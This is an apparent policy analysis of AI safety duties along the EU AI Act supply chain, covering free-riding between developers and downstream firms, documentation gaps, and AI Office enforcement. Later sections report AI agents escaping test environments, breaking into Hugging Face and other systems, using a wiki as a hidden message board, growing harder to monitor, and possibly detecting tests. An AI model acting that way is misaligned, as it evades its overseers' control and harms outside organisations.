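The game combines every kind of safety into a single number. That number describes fine-tuned models poorly, because earlier experiments found that they often improve on one safety benchmark and get worse on another. The differences between kinds of safety also matter for free-riding, because a developer can leave medical errors for a hospital supplier to find, but the supplier can't make up for missing tests on nerve agents. A rule about clinical accuracy gives the developer neither an excuse to skip the nerve-agent tests nor a reason to run them.

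The floors also apply to investment in safety, whereas a testing duty alone doesn't oblige a developer to act on the results. A testing duty would bring the benefits of an upstream floor only if developers fixed the problems they found, or if customers could see the results and buy a safer model.

The game also assumes that the two firms' safety work adds together, so the downstream firm can only improve on what it receives. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, notes that fine-tuning can undo a developer's safety work. If it destroyed half of the developer's contribution, an upstream floor of 0.5 would bring final safety to 0.5 instead of 0.75. Since even benign fine-tuning can remove most of a model's refusals, an upstream duty could improve that kind of safety much less than the game predicts.

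Every firm in the game also obeys its floor. Suppose the developer stops investing because it expects the downstream firm to meet the floor of 0.49, but the regulator never checks. The downstream firm adds its usual 0.25, and the product is only half as safe as it would have been without the rule. The developer would still profit on average from not investing if it thought the chance of enforcement was above about 52%.

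Vague rules make free-riding riskier, though they also have drawbacks. In the game, the developer knows the exact floor before it invests. A real company may have to guess how much testing will satisfy a regulator, and a cautious developer might keep testing so that its customers aren't left with a product they can't sell.

The game has only one developer, so customers can't switch to a safer competitor. Laufer and colleagues think healthy competition between developers could reduce backfiring. Competition between downstream firms may matter too. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), several downstream firms buy from one developer, and minimum safety levels at either end of the chain increase investment in safety. The developer's fees capture only part of the value its safety investment creates, so without a rule it may invest too little. Very strict rules could still drive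 it out of the market.

Exposing a developer to some liability could also discourage it from cutting back. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on the economics of accident law to argue that when several firms can each reduce a harm, any firm that faces no liability will tend to do too little.

For a rule to backfire, firms must also have been doing something about the harm already. Anthropic's voluntary tests for bias and false statements suggest that some developers are doing so. But customers won't pay for an improvement they can't see. For example, a council that buys summarising software may never discover that the software plays down women's care needs. If neither firm was working on that problem, even a weak downstream rule could only help.

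### Evidence from other industries

Laufer and colleagues found few observable effects of AI safety rules, so they look for similar behaviour elsewhere. They mention CompuServe and Prodigy, two American online services of the 1990s. CompuServe didn't moderate what its users posted, and a court held in 1991 that it wasn't liable for defamatory content. Prodigy hired moderators, and in 1995 a court held it liable because it moderated. Congress passed Section 230, the law that protects online services from such claims, partly because it worried that companies would respond to the Prodigy ruling by not moderating at all.

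The two rulings gave companies a reason to take less care, but they punished a firm for its own effort, whereas the rule in the game sets a minimum for the other firm. Congress also acted on a prediction, so we can't tell from the episode how much moderation would have fallen.

The researchers' example of ride-hailing and delivery drivers is more useful for understanding why a large company might welcome a weak rule. California's Proposition 22, passed in 2020, guarantees drivers some pay and a contribution toward their health costs, but classifies them as independent contractors. One study estimated that drivers could earn well below the state's minimum wage once waiting time and expenses are counted. The platforms spent record sums campaigning for the measure, which suggests they expected to gain from it. But the measure concerns pay more than safety, and the platforms themselves have to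 provide the benefits.

Amazon's delivery contractors are the closest match. Journalists documented fatal crashes involving these firms and the strict financial and management policies Amazon used to pressure them. Amazon argued that the contractor was responsible for such crashes. Amazon may have had less reason to invest in safety because the legal duties fell on smaller firms. But the investigations don't compare Amazon's safety spending with what it would have spent under different rules. The crashes might have had the same causes even if the contractors had faced no safety rules.

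None of these cases measures how one firm's safety work changed after the law placed a duty on another. For AI, a useful study would record how much developers test their models for medical errors before and after a rule on medical software takes effect. It would also need to compare any change with testing in fields the rule didn't cover, because developers change their testing for many other reasons.

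### What the game can't say about existing laws

In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer argues that if only a company that summarises doctors' notes has a safety duty, the developer of its AI model may do less. He compares this to a food supplier that might relax its checks if the law made restaurants inspect every ingredient. Laufer writes that the theoretical model is "not a measure of any existing law". It also can't show whether a government should use audits, liability or taxes.

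The EU's rules come closest to this situation for models below the systemic-risk threshold. Developers of these models don't have to do a minimum amount of testing, but companies that build high-risk products on them eventually will. Whether this could backfire depends on how the required level compares with what the two firms would achieve without a rule. Laufer counts a rule as weak only if it requires no more than that. Nobody has established whether the AI Act's requirements are weak in this sense, and most of the technical standards that would help to settle the question are unfinished.

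For high-risk products built on the most capable models, the EU will eventually require testing by both the model's developer and the firm that builds the product. This looks more like the joint rule in the game, but the two duties cover partly different harms. The developer of a very large model could meet its duty on cyberattacks and still leave all the testing for missing medical facts to its customers.

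## Do downstream firms receive the information they need?

In Laufer and colleagues' game, the downstream firm sees how safe the developer has made its model before deciding what to add. Real customers may have much less information. EU law requires the developer of a general-purpose model to document its tests, but the minimum information the developer must give customers doesn't include test results.

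### What customers get and what only the authorities get

Article 53(1)(b) of the AI Act requires developers to provide information to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this information should let them understand the model's capabilities and limitations and meet their own obligations under the Act.

*Annex XII* of the EU AI Act, which the European Commission publishes online, lists the minimum information a developer must give downstream firms. The developer must describe the tasks the model is meant for, its acceptable use policy, its licence, its architecture and its number of parameters. It must also explain how to connect the model to other software and how much text the model can take in. Where applicable, it must describe the type and origin of the data used for training and testing, and how it curated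 that data. The list does not require the developer to report how accurate the model is or whether it treats men and women alike.

Evaluation results go in a separate set of documents under Article 53(1)(a) and Annex XI, which the developer keeps and gives to the AI Office and national authorities on request (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 53 AI Act Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*). Developers of the most capable models also send the AI Office the safety report required by the Code of Practice.

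The Code includes a standard documentation form that marks who should receive each item. According to the copy in IBF Solutions' *Model Documentation Form*, developers supply the items meant for customers without being asked, but supply those meant for authorities only on request. Even the AI Office may therefore not have seen the test results for a model without systemic risk.

Annex XII is only a minimum, and companies that sign the Code promise somewhat more. According to the law firm Kennedys, they must respond within 14 days to a customer's request for information, giving enough detail for the customer to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, subject to confidentiality safeguards. A customer could reasonably argue that this requires sharing some evaluation results, because nobody can understand a model's limitations without them, but the developer could reply that a paragraph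 about known weaknesses is enough.

### A recruitment tool built on someone else's model

Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked out what the maker of a hiring tool would have to show under the Act. The team included staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Their hypothetical tool extracts facts from CVs and job descriptions, scores how well each applicant matches the job and produces a shortlist, and a recruiter makes the final decision. The tool uses another company's model, without fine-tuning it, for several of these steps. They divided the Act's requirements into 94 checks and 488 questions.

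Suppose a small company builds such a tool. Once the postponed high-risk rules apply, it will have to state the tool's accuracy in the instructions it gives employers, and document how accurate the tool is for particular groups of people. It will also have to look for bias and make the tool as resilient as possible to errors, including errors that begin in the model. The table compares what it needs with what Annex XII gives it:

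| What the company needs | Does Annex XII supply it? | Can the company find out by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the developer permits use in hiring | Yes, through the intended tasks and use policy | No need |
| Accuracy on CVs, overall and by group | No | Yes, by testing the finished tool |
| Results of the developer's own bias tests | No | Only by running similar tests |
| Type, origin and curation of the training data | Yes, in general terms | No |
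| Gaps in the training data, such as few CVs from older workers | Not specifically | Rarely |
| Conditions that make the model's answers worse | No | Partly, by trial and error |
| Known security weaknesses and safeguards | No | Partly |
| Notice that the model's behaviour has changed | No | Partly, by repeating tests |
| Records of what happened inside the developer's service | No | No |

A "no" in the middle column matters less when the company can run the test itself. For example, it could test for gender bias by making two copies of each CV that differ only in the applicant's gender. If only the man's copy reached the shortlist in 5 of every 100 pairs, and only the woman's in 2, the company would need about 600 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Testing six characteristics in each of five languages would take 18,000 pairs, or 36,000 CVs. At one cent per CV, running the model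 would cost $360, plus the work of preparing the CVs.

The developer's results would still be useful. With 30 comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, the company should expect one or two false alarms even if the tool is perfectly fair. If the developer's own tests had also found one of the gaps the company sees, the company would know to take that gap seriously. The results might also help it decide whether to rewrite its prompt or look for another model.

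Accuracy is harder to measure, whoever does the testing. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that accuracy presupposes a clear standard for a correct answer. Such a standard exists for whether an applicant has a nursing degree but not for who deserves an interview. The company could measure how often the tool agrees with experienced recruiters, but that would count the recruiters' prejudices as correct. An accuracy score from the model's developer wouldn't solve this problem.

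The company may also need less information about training data than it first appears. Under the amended Act, a firm that builds a high-risk system without training a model must apply the data-quality rules only to its testing data. Knowing what data the model was trained on would help the company explain a bias, but it can comply with these rules without that information.

Punzi and colleagues note that open models allow extra kinds of evidence, such as an analysis of which parts of a CV influenced the score. A company that downloads a model can also keep the same version indefinitely. It may receive less paperwork because of the exemption for open-source models, but it can find out more about the model for itself.

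### The written agreement

The written agreements required by Article 25(4) could fill many of the gaps in the table, because they must cover whatever information, technical access and other help the tool's maker needs to comply fully with the Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added "AI model" to the list of things a supplier might provide, so a model's developer can no longer argue that the rule covers only tools and components.

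The Act leaves the contents of the agreement to the two companies. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms, but Punzi and colleagues reported that it hadn't yet done so. Until it does, a small recruitment company will probably have to negotiate from the developer's draft.

If a company turns a finished general-purpose system, such as an office assistant, into a hiring tool, the amended Article 25(2) lists what the original provider must supply where relevant. The list includes documentation good enough to assess compliance, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. A company that builds directly on a model has no such list and depends on its agreement with the model's developer.

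Trade secrets complicate both cases. In *Article 25*, the European Commission's online copy of the amended text, paragraph 5 protects confidential business information but mentions only paragraphs 2 and 3. Read literally, it doesn't cover the written agreements in paragraph 4. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, Schnurr (2026) points to recital 88, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, which says suppliers shouldn't have to compromise their trade secrets. A developer could therefore still refuse some requests, though its legal argument would be weaker than if the article itself contained a clear rule.

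#### Open models and long chains

Suppliers of free and open-source tools don't need a written agreement, but this exception doesn't cover general-purpose models. Oddly, a university that publishes a small open model doesn't have to prepare the Annex XII information for anyone, yet it apparently needs a written agreement with every company that puts the model into a hiring tool, even though it may not know that any of those companies exist.

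Schnurr proposes that the duty should apply only when the supplier has a direct contract with the maker concerning the high-risk system. This would exempt the university, but it would also leave the recruitment company with no right to information from the people who trained its model. It would also make the special treatment of general-purpose models in the exception nearly pointless.

Longer supply chains cause a similar problem. The recruitment company might buy an assistant that runs on another firm's model. Schnurr thinks each company should ask its own supplier, which would then ask the next one up, because the recruitment company may have no contract with the model's developer and may not even know who it is. This is practical but slow. If three firms each took 14 days to answer, the company would wait six weeks. Each firm could also leave out information that seemed unimportant to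 it.

Even this arrangement may not work for AI agents that call on other services while they run. A search engine's operator cannot tell that a query came from a hiring tool and has no reason to sign an agreement about it.

Schnurr would also let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless their marketing or other conduct showed that they had accepted such uses. His paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, with a disclaimer that they are not responsible for the contents. The limits he proposes would suit large suppliers. But his list of what a supplier might share goes well beyond Annex XII and includes average performance, how it varies between settings, what worsens it and how the supplier tested it.

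### What developers document in practice

The agreements aren't yet compulsory, so the best available evidence is what developers publish. For *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) collected the public repositories created on Hugging Face up to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. They searched for references to the AI Act in more than 4.2 million cards, the pages on which owners describe a model, dataset or demonstration app. Two people then classified the matches by hand.

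Only 1,394 cards mentioned the Act, about one in 3,000. Of the 1,012 model cards among them, 955 included a statement about compliance or who was responsible for it, typically a sentence or a paragraph long. Some owners simply told users that the Act applied to them. One claimed that a model wasn't general-purpose because its training took less than 10^23 FLOP, a threshold that isn't in the Act itself.

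These numbers don't show that customers lack information, because a card could contain everything in Annex XII without naming the Act. Many of the models' owners are also probably hobbyists or researchers with no duty to supply that information, and the study left out cards that weren't in English. About a third of the three million models had no card at all, which is more worrying for anyone choosing a model.

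Mojica-Hanke and colleagues also cite two studies of what the cards contain. Mamirov and others scored 100 model cards against the Act's documentation requirements for high-risk systems, and found that most included technical details but safety information was largely missing. Kapitsaki examined 11,682 cards for popular datasets. Only 6.81% had a section on bias and limitations, and 3.47% described the source data. A recruitment company could use such cards to learn how to run a model, but would often find little about how it might fail.

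Large commercial developers can do much better. Anthropic's published report on Mythos Preview included bias results that Annex XII wouldn't have required it to share with customers. But a stereotyping score doesn't directly test whether a hiring tool ranks women lower, and the developer can publish less next time.

Documentation rules can also reduce the choice of models. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues quote the owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two image generators, who said they had deprecated both partly in anticipation of the Act's requirements. Better documentation of other models might not have helped a customer that depended on one of these two very much.

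### Reasons to keep results back

Developers have some good reasons not to share everything. A detailed account of how testers defeated a model's safeguards would help others do the same, and test questions lose their value once they are public. Performance figures can be commercially sensitive, and a developer with thousands of customers could spend a lot of time answering vague requests. Schnurr worries that these would delay responses to useful requests, and that some suppliers would stop serving high-risk fields such as medicine.

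These reasons apply to some results much more than others. The recruitment company needs to know whether the model scores applicants differently by gender, age or ethnic background, not how to jailbreak it, and these bias results would give an attacker almost nothing. A bad result might embarrass the developer and send customers to a competitor, but that is one of the main benefits of disclosure. Raman and colleagues argue that disclosure can improve fairness, because companies sometimes change their products to avoid bad publicity, but warn that it can do harm if it exposes sensitive information or takes too much effort for the benefit.

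For a hiring tool, there is a strong case for sharing bias and reliability results by default and making the developer justify any exception. The case for sharing dangerous-capability results by default is much weaker. A customer might need to know that a model can write working cyberattacks, so that it can limit the tools it connects to the model, but it doesn't need the attacks themselves.

Schnurr suggests three channels, depending on how sensitive the information is. A developer would publish general facts, share more sensitive results with individual customers under a confidentiality agreement, and show the most sensitive material to a regulator or a trusted third party. Telling a regulator may not satisfy Article 25(4), which requires the supplier to help the maker of the system. A third party is easier to arrange by contract. An auditor could confirm that the developer had fixed a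 security flaw without describing it, which would probably be enough for the recruitment company. But the company couldn't use an auditor's general approval to work out how often its own tool makes mistakes.

### A test report that a customer can use

A standard report would save developers from answering the same questions repeatedly and let customers compare models. The Code's documentation form could be a starting point, but the part that customers receive would need to include evaluation results. An entry on gender bias would be useful to the recruitment company only if it gave the exact model version, the instructions used, the languages tested, the number of CVs and whether a person or another model judged the answers. Earlier studies found that results can change with the language, the instructions and the grader.

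A reported gap is of little use without the number of CVs tested, which is easy to overlook. If a developer reports a gap of three percentage points between men and women after testing 200 pairs like those in the example above, the margin of error is about 3.6 points, so there may be no gap. With 5,000 pairs, the margin is about 0.7 points and the gap is almost certainly real.

Even a good report won't describe the finished tool, so customers also need to test the model themselves. Anyone who pays for a hosted model can test it on CVs, but the recruitment company lacks early access to the next version, the developer's own test questions, and the service's internal records when something goes wrong. Developers could give customers in high-risk fields early access and the test questions without revealing how they built the model, provided that the customers kept the questions confidential.

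Developers also need information from downstream firms, because some faults appear only in a customer's product. If a recruitment company finds that the model misreads foreign qualifications, the developer could warn other customers with similar products only if it hears about the problem and knows who those customers are. The customer disclosure that Raman and colleagues propose would at least require the developer to keep track of its customers.

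Telling downstream firms about updates may be the cheapest remedy. Suppose the recruitment company checks 200 CVs every week, and its tool normally extracts the applicant's qualifications correctly from 90% of them. The developer then changes the model, and the rate falls to 86%. The company should now expect 28 errors a week instead of 20. But even at the old rate, chance would produce a week with at least 28 errors about twice a year, so the company might reasonably ignore the first bad week and perhaps the second. If the developer had announced the change, the company could have checked 2,000 CVs straight away. It would have found about 280 errors where it expected 200, too many to blame on chance, and could have warned employers before they rejected anyone because of a misread CV.

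## Can regulators enforce the duty along the chain?

If a supplier changes a model without warning or refuses to explain its weaknesses, a recruitment company that relies on it needs a regulator that can intervene. In the EU, the AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most of the products that other firms build on them. A missing transplant assessment in our hospital software could therefore involve two regulators, one for the model and one for the prompt. The European Commission says enforcement also depends on member states giving their authorities enough resources.

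### Finding the firms

In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023), Cobbe, Veale and Singh argue that a firm usually sees little of the chain beyond the companies it deals with directly, a limit they call the "accountability horizon". The hospital knows the company that sold it the summarising software. That company knows which cloud service it pays, but perhaps not whose data went into the model. The model's developer may never have heard of the hospital.

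Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, tried to reconstruct the chain from public documents. They began with 36 model developers and ran Google searches on each, month by month, from November 2022 to October 2026. They then used a language model to extract from more than 13,000 documents who supplied, financed or worked with whom. The resulting map covers about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 after stricter filtering. The researchers tried to check 50 of the relationships by hand. They found that 45 were correct and one had the wrong status, but they couldn't verify the other four, in some cases because the web page had disappeared.

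The map records some connections that an official might not guess, such as ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, using OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft. If we count only supply relationships between organisations, 852 organisations are within two steps downstream of OpenAI, and 611 are within two steps downstream of the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

Relationships involving models are also concentrated, with a tenth of the companies accounting for about 85% of them. This makes it easier for a regulator to supervise developers, because it has few firms to watch. However, the figure counts reported relationships rather than sales, and the search started from large developers.

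The map omits private contracts, and its searches were run in English from San Francisco, so a Spanish company that sells summarising software to three hospitals would probably be absent. About 80% of the relationships appear in only one document, often a press release or news story. The dataset also has no separate field for model version, which officials would need if a fault affected one version but not the next.

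A regulator could use such a map to see that many clinical products depend on the same developer, but not to identify which hospitals to warn. It could identify them only if the law required each firm to record its suppliers, business customers and model versions, much as EU food companies record whom they buy from and sell to.

### Which model came from which

With open-weight models, officials also need to trace which model was built from which. The summarising company might download a medical model that a university had fine-tuned from a start-up's general chatbot, which the start-up had made from a Chinese developer's original. If the original has a fault, officials need to know which later models inherited it. They also need to identify the original to apply the EU's one-third compute rule. Cen and colleagues mention earlier attempts to map these relationships, by Laufer and others for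 a single platform and by Bommasani and others for families of models.

The simplest way to find out which model another was built from is to read what its owner declares. Hugging Face lets owners name the parent model on a model's card, but Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found that about a third of the public models there had no card. If each owner had a two-thirds chance of naming the parent correctly, independently of the others, an investigator could follow a chain of three links in only about 30% of cases (2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3).

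Comparing the models' weights is harder to evade. A short fine-tune barely changes most of a model's parameters, so the result is much closer to its parent than to a model trained from scratch. The comparison becomes less reliable after long further training, or if the modifier has merged several models. It fails if a firm trains a new model on another model's answers, because the two sets of weights have no common starting point.

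An investigator also needs the weights of both the product's model and the suspected parent model. If the product runs on a company's own server, an outsider can only send the same questions to both and compare the answers, and the product's prompt and filters will have changed its answers. The AI Office can demand better access, but only from a company it already has reason to investigate.

### Foreign and open-weight models

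Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the AI Office's powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. A developer from outside the EU normally has to appoint a representative there, who keeps its documents and answers officials' questions. This works reasonably well for an American company that sells access to a model on its own servers, because the company wants to keep its European customers and can switch off their access if the AI Office orders it to.

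A Chinese open-weight model is a harder case. In May 2025, DeepSeek released R1-0528, one of the models OpenAI compared with gpt-oss, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. Uploading the weights counts as supplying the model in the EU. DeepSeek reported that the base model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula for training compute, 6 × parameters × tokens, gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

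Unless the Commission designated the model, the exemption for free and open models would therefore cover DeepSeek and also excuse it from appointing a representative. DeepSeek would need only a copyright policy and a summary of its training data, and the AI Office could not judge from either whether the model is safe.

A successor trained with slightly more than three times as much compute would be subject to the full set of duties, including evaluation. If DeepSeek ignored them, the Commission could fine the company, but might struggle to collect the money if DeepSeek had no offices or assets in Europe. The Commission could also order DeepSeek to withdraw the model, and DeepSeek could delete the files from Hugging Face, but the copies on European servers would keep working. The AI Office might also be unable to stop a hospital supplier from using its copy merely because the developer had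 broken the rules.

Some developers don't license their models for use in Europe. The licence for Hunyuan-A13B, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Tencent released in June 2025, excludes the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea. If our summarising company ignored this and built the model into software for a Spanish hospital, it would count as the model's provider in Tencent's place. Officials could easily reach the company, but it couldn't describe training data it had never seen, and it would have no right to Tencent's help.

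Holding the summarising company responsible makes sense if the developer sincerely intends the exclusion. But a developer can add an exclusion to a licence with almost no effort, and Europeans can still download the weights.

### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Act gives the Commission, acting through the AI Office, powers that become more intrusive at each step. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, sets them out:

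| Article | Power | What it could mean for our upstream developer |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Hand over test records and an explanation of how it chose the tests |
| 92 | Evaluate the model | Give officials or outside experts access to the model, including source code |
| 93 | Require changes | Add safeguards, restrict the model in the EU, or withdraw or recall it |
| 101 | Impose fines | Pay up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

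The AI Office can evaluate a model when the documents leave important questions open, or when its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts warns of a systemic risk. Before demanding access or changes, it may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the promise legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases, in which companies often change their conduct without a formal finding that they broke the law. This approach could produce quick fixes, or vague promises if officials are too eager to avoid a dispute.

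*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that AI providers can be fined just for refusing to answer a request or for giving a wrong or misleading answer. The Commission sets these fines directly. Christoph thinks this avoids a weakness of EU privacy law, which 27 national authorities enforce at different speeds.

The two limits on fines are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. Testing one model for four severe risks was estimated earlier to cost $320,000, so if a dollar is worth roughly a euro, even a 0.06% chance of the maximum fine would make the tests worth running. A developer with €100 million in turnover faces at most €15 million, so the chance would have to be about 2%. Real fines would probably be well below the maximum, which raises both percentages. Still, a large developer could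 have reason to run the tests even if it thinks a fine is unlikely, as long as it thinks officials might notice when it doesn't.

### Checking declared compute and test results

An open letter to EU leaders, described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), argues that the EU currently relies on developers' own declarations for the most demanding duties. Three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote the letter with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and evaluation results.

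Training compute, which can be estimated from the number of parameters and training tokens, determines which developers must evaluate their models. Anyone can count the parameters of an open-weight model, but the number of training tokens comes from the developer. For a closed model, both figures come from the developer.

Officials could check a developer's declared training compute against its computing bills. If a developer declares 8 × 10^24 FLOP but used 1.2 × 10^25, which is over the systemic-risk threshold, the run would have taken 8.3 million chip-hours instead of 5.6 million at the chip speed assumed earlier. At $2 an hour, the accounts should show about $5.6 million in extra spending. The developer could say that the extra hours went on failed experiments or a different model, so officials would also need records of individual training runs. They can ask the developer for these under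 Article 91, but that article concerns model providers, so a cloud company could perhaps decline to confirm them.

Test results are easier to check, because the AI Office can repeat a test. Suppose a developer reports that its model completes a dangerous task in 2% of attempts, and officials see six successes in 100. If the reported rate were right, the chance of seeing at least six would be below 2%. A short repeat can expose a large understatement, but detecting a smaller one, such as a true rate of 3%, would take about 1,700 attempts, which is impractical if each is a long simulated attack.

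The developer might also have an innocent explanation. Officials may have given the model better tools or clearer instructions, so they need the original settings and full records before they accuse anyone of cheating. A model that detects when it is being tested could also produce misleading results for both the regulator and the developer.

The EU has begun to get this kind of access. Cornelißen reports that by 10 September 2026 the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The tests cover cyberattacks, only one of the four risks that every signatory to the EU's Code of Practice must assess.

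### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the safety questions concerned how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The AI Office also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules.

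Virkkunen said not every developer received the safety questions, because the Commission had already been talking closely to some of them. The reported questions are mostly about procedures, so a developer could describe giving outside evaluators generous access without revealing what the evaluators found.

The Commission became more forceful on 11 September, when its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen notes that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. The incidents, which included the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, involved AI agents that had left their test environments and reached other organisations' systems.

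By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about such attacks, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Uuk, citing a spokesperson, writes that the Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have changed their safety practices. It has also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

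Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The pace resembles the start of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Christoph recalls that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's main duties taking effect, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. Officials may therefore need until at least late 2027 to show whether they can punish a developer that tests its models badly.

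#### Do the powers cover models still in testing?

The companies have a plausible defence, because the AI Act exempts research and the models escaped during tests. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission holds that a developer's duties run from the start of a large pre-training run until it retires the model.

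*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes a disagreement among experts over the AI Office's legal powers. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel calls the Act "product legislation" because its rules mostly depend on a company placing something on the market, so using the AI Office's powers on an unreleased model raises difficult questions of interpretation. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the AI Office has the legal powers but lacks political backing, money and technical expertise.

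A ban on an unreleased model would also achieve little. Harshvardhan Pandit of the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin points out that a developer can say it has shut one model down and is using another. He suggests that regulators could instead require specific precautions, such as restricting a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the safety problem.

### How officials learn of an incident

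The Hugging Face break-in was an early test of whether regulators hear about serious problems. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly in July and notified the EU under the AI Act, according to Euractiv. This is roughly how the system should work, but it depended on OpenAI detecting the intrusion, recognising it as reportable and deciding to comply.

It worked less well for an incident in May, when OpenAI's models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public service for sharing software. Researchers published an account of the incident on 11 September. Soares notes that the Commission has admitted OpenAI didn't file the required report. The duty to report serious incidents already applied in May, but the Commission couldn't fine developers until August. It is unclear whether the Commission could fine OpenAI for still not having reported the incident by August.

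In a third case, OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. The Act requires reports "without undue delay". OpenAI did file a report, but Regnier wouldn't say when it arrived. Cornelißen cites reporting by The Next Web that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks before confirming it publicly.

Officials learned of the RubyGems case from outsiders and of the Hugging Face case from the developer. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that the AI Office's own monitoring found either. All these incidents left traces on other people's computers, which gave outsiders a chance to notice them. A model that plays down women's care needs doesn't break into anyone's computers, so a regulator that relies on incident reports would probably never hear of it.

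### Why a customer might not complain

Downstream firms are well placed to notice that kind of fault, and Article 89(2) of the Act lets them complain about a model's developer. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains the procedure. The complainant fills in a form in any official EU language, explains why it qualifies as a downstream provider and gives enough detail for officials to assess the case. The Commission treats complaints as confidential but doesn't accept anonymous ones.

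Confidentiality may not hide a complainant's identity. If only one customer has asked a developer why its model leaves out transplant assessments, and the AI Office then asks the same question, the developer can guess who complained. It might respond with slower support, a higher price at the next renewal or no renewal. No published evidence shows that developers have done this, but a small company that depends on one supplier could reasonably worry about it. The complainant alone would bear this risk, though every customer would benefit from better information.

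An employee of the summarising company might be able to use the AI Office's separate whistleblower tool, which does accept anonymous reports. It lets people with a professional connection to AI providers or deployers report possible violations that endanger health, fundamental rights or public trust.

A company willing to complain may also find that its problem falls outside the complaint channel, which covers only Articles 53 to 55. If our summarising company complained that the developer had withheld its bias results, the developer could reply that Article 53's minimum list for customers doesn't include test results. If the developer refused to sign the written agreement that high-risk products will need, the complaint would concern Article 25 and have to go elsewhere. The channel will be most useful when a developer has provided no documentation at all.

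### Thirty-six people

The AI Office unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Pour Demain estimated that the EU needs at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, more than four times as many. The organisation campaigns for strong enforcement, so its estimate may be high.

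A rough calculation suggests that a staff of 160 would not be excessive for the AI Office. On the earlier assumptions about severe-risk testing, repeating a developer's full assessment takes 400 person-days. If each person works 220 days a year, repeating the assessments of 20 models annually would take about 36 people. Those 36 would have no time to read safety reports, follow up information requests, investigate incidents or handle complaints, which the office also has to do. With a staff of 160, it would have about 124 people for that work.

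Repeating every assessment would be wasteful. If officials fully checked a random quarter of the 20 models each year, the work would take about nine people, and a developer that released one model a year would still face a 25% chance of a check. That risk and the possible fines would probably deter a large developer from inventing results.

The AI Office can also appoint outside experts, and it has hired Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser. But according to Christoph, independent evaluators qualified to test the most advanced models are even scarcer than the AI Office's own staff. Under the Code of Practice, developers turn to the same small group for their outside evaluations, so some experts may have to refuse official work because the company under investigation has recently paid them.

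The AI Office now also supervises AI products whose maker developed the underlying model, and those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities will handle nearly all of the work on everyday harms from clinical or recruitment software, but they are still waiting for the postponed high-risk rules.

### What money, law and technology could fix

The staff shortage would be easiest to fix with money. Another 124 people, at an assumed €120,000 a year each, would cost about €15 million a year, which equals the maximum fine for a single small developer. Training enough evaluators would take longer than finding the money, but neither would require amending the Act.

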